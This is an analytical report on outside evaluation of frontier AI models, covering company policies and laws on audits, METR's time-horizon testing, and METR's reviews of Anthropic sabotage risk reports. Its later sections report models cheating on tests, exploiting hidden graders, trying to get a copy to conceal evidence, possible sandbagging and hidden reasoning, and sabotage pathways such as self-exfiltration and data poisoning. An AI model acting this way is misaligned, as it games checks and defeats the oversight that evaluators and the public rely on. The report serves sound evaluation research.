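The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for outside tests of a model's abilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. Much the same conditions apply to outside attempts to break the model's safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI could hardly breach these provisions, because it decides whether the conditions apply. It is now rewriting the framework and could add a firmer rule.

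The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 were even looser. They made consulting outside experts optional, and none of them required an independent evaluation before a release.

| Policy | Must an outsider check? | What triggers the check | What it covers | Who picks the outsider | Can the company change the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, external review (2026) | Yes, when triggered | A significantly redacted risk report on a highly capable model, or a request from the Trust | The evidence, reasoning and redactions in the risk report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Yes, after consulting the Trust |
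| Anthropic, procedural review (2026) | Yes | About a year passing | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Anthropic | Yes, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI (2025) | Only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | OpenAI's judgement, if testing is available | The model's abilities or its safeguards | OpenAI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (2025) | No | The company's discretion | Whatever the company asks about | The company | Yes |

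Companies often do more than these policies and laws require. OpenAI let METR and SecureBio test its models, and in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, which its own policy did not require. But a company that invites evaluators by choice can stop with its next model, and outsiders could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which the companies commit themselves to four layers of checks:

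1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
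4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

National Law Review explains that the Accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties, and assigns no government agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, has since proposed legislation of his own.

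The phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor has to find out. Suppose a company sets its monitoring system to examine one in every hundred tasks that its AI agents carry out. An auditor can confirm that the system examines that share. Judging whether the share is large enough would take an adequacy review, which the Accord does not clearly require. An auditor might raise the question anyway, but could leave it out and still comply with the text.

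The Accord is also not a scaling commitment. It sets no capability threshold, and no audit finding would oblige a company to delay a model. A company must fix problems that come up, but the Accord sets no deadline and no rule on whether the model can stay in use in the meantime.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, as CNA reported. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord. The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

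These dates fall in an awkward order, because each company must hire its auditor up to a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. An auditor that signs a contract in December will have to negotiate its access, timetable and right to publish without knowing exactly what it will check. It could ask for a clause that reopens those terms once the standards exist. Without one, a company could meet the December deadline with a contract that lets the auditor do very little.

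The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what would make one independent. It does not specify how auditors should test the controls, what they should report, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. Nor does it set out what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so six favourable reports might be based on quite different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but they would then be helping to write the rules for their own audits.

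National Law Review is fairly optimistic about the arrangement as a template for future regulation. Many industries already combine internal controls with outside testing and board oversight, and a law that requires effective controls should stay relevant longer than one that prescribes how to build an AI model. That is a good argument for the structure, but it gives little reason to trust a particular audit under the Accord, because nobody has to publish the findings and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

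### European and American law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but it lets companies do this testing themselves. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, is stricter and includes rules on outside evaluation in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

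A company that signs that chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. A company that finds no qualified evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

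The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates. But the company makes the comparison itself, so an error in its tests could also remove the outside check that might have caught the error. The exception for failed searches could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. A company that uses either exception has to justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office, which gives some protection against abuse. The company also picks the evaluator, but it cannot rewrite the code as it can its own policy.

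California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to use third-party evaluators. A 2024 California bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

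If one company reports that an outside laboratory tested its new model for four weeks, and another reports that it involved no third parties, both have complied with California's disclosure rule. If both had also signed the European code, the second company would need one of the code's two exceptions. Disclosure still has some value, because customers, investors and journalists can compare the reports and ask the second company why it didn't involve any third parties.

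SB 53 can have a stronger effect by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A firm promise of outside review in a framework therefore becomes a legal duty, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the wording vague. The company can also change the framework on its own, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

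A company's best-known policy may not be the document that the law covers. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If Anthropic skipped an external review that the policy requires, it would break a public promise but not necessarily California law. To find out whether a promise is enforceable, an outsider has to check which document contains it.

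New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after a deal with legislators brought it close to California's law. Both laws rely on published frameworks and disclosure, and do much less to require outside checks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic sees the spread of such laws as a success for its policy because both states made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

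### Government access before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government early access to their most advanced models. The National Security Agency has a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The review period was cut from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the signed order after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

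Thirty days is longer than many private evaluators get, and an intelligence agency can test for dangers it would not discuss with a nonprofit. But the public knows little about how the arrangement works. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met leading AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, which the administration was not publishing. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

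Secrecy may be justified for test results that would help an attacker. It is harder to justify for the rules, such as which models qualify and what happens if the government finds a problem. If the rules are secret, an outsider cannot tell whether a model went on sale because it passed a government test, because the 30 days ran out, or because the company never offered it for testing.

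## How do evaluators test whether a model has crossed a threshold?

To judge whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, evaluators measure something safer that they expect to accompany that ability, because a direct test would require someone to make a weapon. They then infer from the result whether the model has crossed the threshold. This inference takes several steps, and doing the later ones carefully doesn't correct a mistake in an early one.

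### From a threshold to a conclusion

The evaluator first works out what must be true for a model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to a novice, so the evaluator needs to know where novices get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck" assessments, in which experts identify the abilities someone would need and testers measure whether a model supplies them. The experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. If they think novices lack knowledge when the real obstacle is handling living cells, they may flag a harmless model as dangerous or miss one that can coach people well through laboratory work.

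The evaluator then picks a task to stand in for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Such exercises may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems. The difficulty also has to be right, since a test that every model passes gives no warning, and one that every model fails can't detect dangers that require less skill.

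Testers next try to draw out the model's full abilities, a step called elicitation. A model with its normal safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score may only reflect refusals. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained to answer any request. They also choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps, and decide how much text the model may produce before they stop it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR makes these adjustments on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the real test on a larger, separate set. Tuning the setup on the test tasks themselves would inflate the score. However much effort testers put in, they can't prove that someone else couldn't get the model to perform better.

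An automatic grader can fail a run because the task was broken, or pass one in which the model cheated. METR searches the results for signs of cheating, and several people check the suspicious runs. Luck also affects the results, so METR runs each task six times.

The evaluator also needs a safety margin, because users may find better tools than the testers had, and the next model may be much stronger. Suppose a company sets its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and its current model can manage tasks of 8 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that the length of software task that leading models can handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, new models would reach the threshold in about seven months. If better tools would let the current model manage 16-hour tasks, the time left would be about four months.

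Finally, the evaluator draws a conclusion, often worded too strongly. Completing a task without cheating shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it in a form the testers did not manage to bring out. A low score usually supports, at most, the conclusion that the evaluator looked hard and did not find the ability in the version tested, with the tools tested.

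### What outside testers add

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a company's work, testing whether its conclusions hold up under different methods, and supplementing its expertise or staff.

An outsider can check a result by repeating the company's test with the same prompts and scoring rules, examining the test's design, or following the argument from the results to the decision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can expose a scoring error or show that a slight change of wording changes the answer, but it won't reveal that the test measures the wrong skill. Someone who reads the design could notice that problem, but would miss a fault that only appears when the test runs.

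An outside evaluator that tests robustness uses its own methods. If two quite different tests agree, the conclusion is better supported than if one test gave the same result twice. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the field has few technical standards and the two tests may have measured different things.

Outsiders can supplement the company's work by designing a specialist test or providing extra testers at a busy time. This can greatly improve the company's assessment, but it doesn't give the public an independent opinion of that assessment.

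OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples of all three. METR and SecureBio ran their own tests on GPT-5. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, as an attacker might, to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method over several weeks. It changed the training in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions.

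OpenAI also asked biologists to work through their own scenarios, from start to finish, with a helpful-only model. The biologists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice rating is weaker evidence, because an expert has to imagine what would confuse a beginner.

### A trial with real beginners

A randomised trial can measure how much AI models help novices, so evaluators don't have to rely on experts' guesses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models from mid-2025. The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

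About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

This is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so by a rough calculation AI could have raised the completion rate by as much as 6 percentage points. That result would easily satisfy a rule that required a company to rule out a rise of 20 points, like the illustrative clause earlier. Yet a rise of 6 points from 7% would nearly double the number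 of people who succeed. For very hard tasks, a threshold should probably limit the relative increase as well.

The result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. Nobody knows how to convert progress on software tasks into progress at coaching a beginner in a laboratory. A company that cited the trial to show that its current model was below a biology threshold would be relying on a test of an older model. The trial's design is still worth repeating, and its result is a reason for caution, because a model's high score on written biology questions may not translate into success in the laboratory.

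### What a time horizon measures

For thresholds that concern autonomous work or AI research, METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for two hours.

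METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

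where *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

The curve doesn't show how much a model's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

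In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He considers the tasks artificial because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other AI agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also considers the human sample too small and too biased. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks, and says its times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. A large rise on the same tasks does show that models have improved at something, so the measure shouldn't be dismissed altogether, but it is a weak basis for saying that a model has reached a threshold defined by real work.

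OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate of the time horizon of an OpenAI model released months earlier was about 11 hours. The results are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and scoring differ, but OpenAI's own work seems to be much harder for its agents than METR's tests.

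### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

That earlier model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested before its release in June. OpenAI gave METR the final version, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). It also provided instructions for setting up its coding tools.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In other tasks, its intermediate submissions included exploits to reveal information about the hidden tests. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

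| How the cheating runs count | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three rules for handling cheating solves the problem. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The cheating showed some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but not whether Sol can do research.

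METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That judgement was probably right, but a trend predicts what a typical new model can do, and evaluators test each model in large part to catch any that are atypical.

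METR (2026) took a different approach to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, asking whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its own testing used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR said it did not intend to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could therefore use the results as evidence about a threshold, but it couldn't claim METR had confirmed that the model was above or below it.

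### Models that recognise a test

Cheating tends to raise a model's score. Testers also worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. Sandbagging is harder to notice than cheating because the result looks like a failure from lack of ability.

Evaluators can read a model's chain of thought to look for sandbagging and scheming that its answers alone would not reveal. OpenAI gave several outside groups access to GPT-5's chain of thought for this purpose. METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment.

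This defence works only if a model has to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, and if what it writes is a fair guide to what it is doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that found the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of the evidence came from the companies, which described how their models work and stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company had penalised suspicious thoughts during training, its model might have learned to leave them out of its written reasoning, and a clean transcript would be much weaker evidence of what the model was doing.

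METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of its own. It thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice something worse. A later model with fewer observed incidents might be behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better. METR was concerned about hiding because OpenAI's incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

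### The assurance checklist

An evaluator who cannot see inside a company has to ask it for some of the facts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it supplemented its tests with an assurance checklist, a set of factual statements about training and testing for OpenAI to confirm. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three dangers METR considered: that the model could automate AI research, copy itself and operate outside human control, or carry out strategic sabotage.

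These statements matter because a low score supports a conclusion only if certain other things are true, and an evaluator who can only send prompts to the model cannot establish them. The version the evaluator tested must be about as capable as the one the company releases. The company's staff must not have obtained much better results with tools they did not share. If the evaluator relies on the chain of thought, the company must not have trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning.

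A company's confirmation is weaker evidence than a test, and the risk of error grows with each statement the evaluator relies on. If a conclusion rests on eight statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being accurate, there is about a 15% chance that at least one is wrong. A checklist is still useful because the evaluator would otherwise have to make the same assumptions silently. The company's answers are definite claims that its staff can dispute and a later auditor can compare with its records. The company also needs to renew these claims, because it may change how it trains its models. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's wider study of company risks.

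### Short tests and longer tasks

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review possible cheating. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half of what the AEF-1 standard suggests. Extra computers can speed up the runs, but they help much less with the human work of finding the right setup and investigating odd results. Hurried testers are therefore likely to underestimate a model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

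Many of the tests are also too easy for current models, a problem that more time would not fix. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks used for the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already do many of them. The version that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

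The curve needs failures as well as successes to show where a model's ability runs out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, could move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 16 hours might really be at 7 or 37. An error of that size hardly matters for studying the trend, but it could change whether a model is judged to be past a threshold.

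Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of specialists' time. If a task takes a specialist a month, and three specialists must attempt each of 30 tasks, the human comparison alone takes more than seven years of working time. By the time it was ready, those tasks might also be too easy for the newest models.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the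 results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tasks with answers that a computer can check are the easiest for companies to train models on and for evaluators to build tests from. A high score on such a test may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do at choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear and hard to define. Tests of judgement avoid this problem but depend on the opinions of human scorers, who may disagree.

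METR is also trying a method that does not require a task too hard for the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because the method compares groups of people, it can detect progress even when both models are good at the task. But the study measures only one task, and a threshold for automated research would still need to specify how large a speed-up, over how much of a company's work, is too large.

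## How does an outsider judge a company's argument that risk is low?

Tests produce evidence about a model, but someone still has to argue from that evidence to a conclusion about risk. Anthropic made its first full argument of this kind, about Claude Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it released on 28 October 2025 with a review by METR. The report describes the exercise as practice, because no Anthropic model had yet crossed the threshold at which the company's policy would require such an argument.

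### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

The report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover people misusing the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and supported this with three general claims about Opus 4:

- The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
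- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough, so it also examined nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe:

1. Doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general.
2. Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research.
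3. Planting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models.
4. Corrupting the training data of future models.
5. Leaking secrets to damage Anthropic.
6. Copying itself out of the company and operating independently.
7. Running inside the company for a long time without permission.
8. Sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers.
9. Sabotaging decisions in major governments.

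For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's monitoring, and anything specific to that pathway. A model's unreliability is more reassuring when the sabotage would need a long, careful plan than when a single action would be enough. Anthropic was least able to rule out the leaks, though it considered them the furthest from a catastrophe.

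### What METR received

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks. Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also shared the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy, as well as samples of data from its misalignment tests. METR had permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist like the one METR had used with OpenAI, but METR could not publish the answers.

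METR then asked Anthropic how it had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that early versions of the model sometimes adopted, how it had estimated the increase in computing power between models, and whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

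METR could not verify the estimates of computing power. These estimates mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being similar to earlier models, which people had already used widely without a catastrophe. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their answers would match. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

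### How METR graded the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses each major claim on three criteria:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that a little more information could easily resolve.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether Anthropic was as confident as the evidence justified.
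- **Agreement:** whether METR thought that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supported the claim.

A reviewer can agree with a claim and still reject some of the reasoning for it. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks suggested a limit on how complex a plan it could carry out. METR thought this was almost no evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. But METR accepted from other evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks.

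METR graded each issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim but did not, in METR's view, affect the conclusion. A critical issue probably would affect it. METR found no critical issues. It agreed with the claim about unreliability and mostly agreed with the claims about hiding and about dangerous goals. It also agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk.

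METR reviewed the passages that Anthropic wanted to remove from the public version of the report. It considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell which parts of the argument were missing.

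METR found the redactions justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden information about differences between models because METR had relied on that information in its own judgement. Readers of the final version learned that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power, but they were not given the figure.

### Could the model hide bad intentions?

The main disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could have bad aims without mentioning them in its chain of thought. Anthropic (2025) had some good evidence against this. In one test, the model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. With its chain of thought switched on, Opus 4 never managed to avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic argued that deliberate deception could explain such results only if the model had recognized the test and decided to perform badly without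 writing any of this down, and had also given few signs of its motive elsewhere.

METR replied that a model might not need to work this out. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results and can teach it habits. If a model gets more reward for cheating when it doesn't mention it, it may learn to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning without planning to. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic claimed that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but leaving a thought out may be quite a simple task.

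Models may also find it easy to recognise a test. In one set of simulated tests, Anthropic found clear written signs in about 5% of conversations that the model knew it was being tested, and its behaviour in those conversations changed little. But this method counts only the cases where the model showed in writing that it knew. If a model recognised 60% of its tests and mentioned it in one of every twelve it recognised, the figure would also be 5%.

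METR worried that the model might have learned to cheat less visibly instead of stopping, because Anthropic had trained it not to repeat the reward hacks that Anthropic caught. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic observed that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the hacks in its code. It expected the mentions to have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide the hacks, but METR did not think it was obvious what rates to expect.

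The concern became more serious when METR asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this might not be true. In its published report, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It also mentions internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions. Anthropic revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

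METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much with a hidden motive. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive setup, perhaps one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, could get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably. Even then, the model would probably fall far short of the general ability needed to pose a sabotage risk. METR also considered its experience with previous models. The disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

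This reasoning is less reassuring about sabotage that takes little skill. One significant issue METR raised was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR noted that current models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions. It still agreed that these pathways contributed little risk, but that conclusion relied more on the company's precautions and the model's apparent goals.

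### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have gone. Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages, so the totals may not reflect every change.

An issue can also disappear without the model becoming safer, because Anthropic could resolve a criticism by adding an explanation, correcting an overstatement or showing METR more evidence. The company says its edits after 20 August focused on clarifying the existing situation, not on adding safeguards, so the lower count is a sign of a better argument but not of lower risk. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled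 some of the disagreements.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic could rely less on its models' incompetence. It described its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 put more weight on evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic argued that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. It also argued that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's security and monitoring. The report examined eight pathways this time, leaving out leaks.

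METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again reports no critical issues. But METR rates itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals, and raises two major objections.

One concern was that the alignment assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios. Anthropic generated new scenarios for each run, but METR still expected models to recognise them as artificial, and wanted to know how often this happened and whether it changed the models' behaviour. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. The assessment could therefore have missed other problems, some of them possibly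 worse.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do independently. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Originally, three of the 16 had considered this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests.

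Anthropic settled some of METR's other doubts by answering questions privately. For example, Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to score each training environment (a set of tasks with rules for rewarding the model) for signs that it might encourage the model to seek power. METR learned that this scan had failed on 4% of the environments but that people had done a basic check of those, so it downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

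In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its test of secret side tasks had problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at them than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR seems to have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion more firmly than with the argument for it. It said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to finish before a model's release won't have that evidence, and neither will one reviewing a model that a company keeps for internal use.

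METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report on 3 March. METR published reviews of both versions. In the second review, it removed two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues it removed was that Anthropic paid too little attention to ways misalignment could arise outside reinforcement learning. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Its overall judgement and both major objections stayed the same.

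METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version, which is good advice for anyone who wants to know how well a company reasons about risk without a reviewer's help. Publishing both reviews also lets readers see which criticisms Anthropic answered. In 2025, readers got only a footnote with the totals.

### Making an independent assessment

When METR reviews a company's argument, the company has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. METR can find weak steps in the argument, but it is less likely to notice a danger the company never considered. In both sabotage reviews, METR accepted that if every listed pathway contributed little risk, the overall risk was low. That inference holds only if the list covers the most important dangers.

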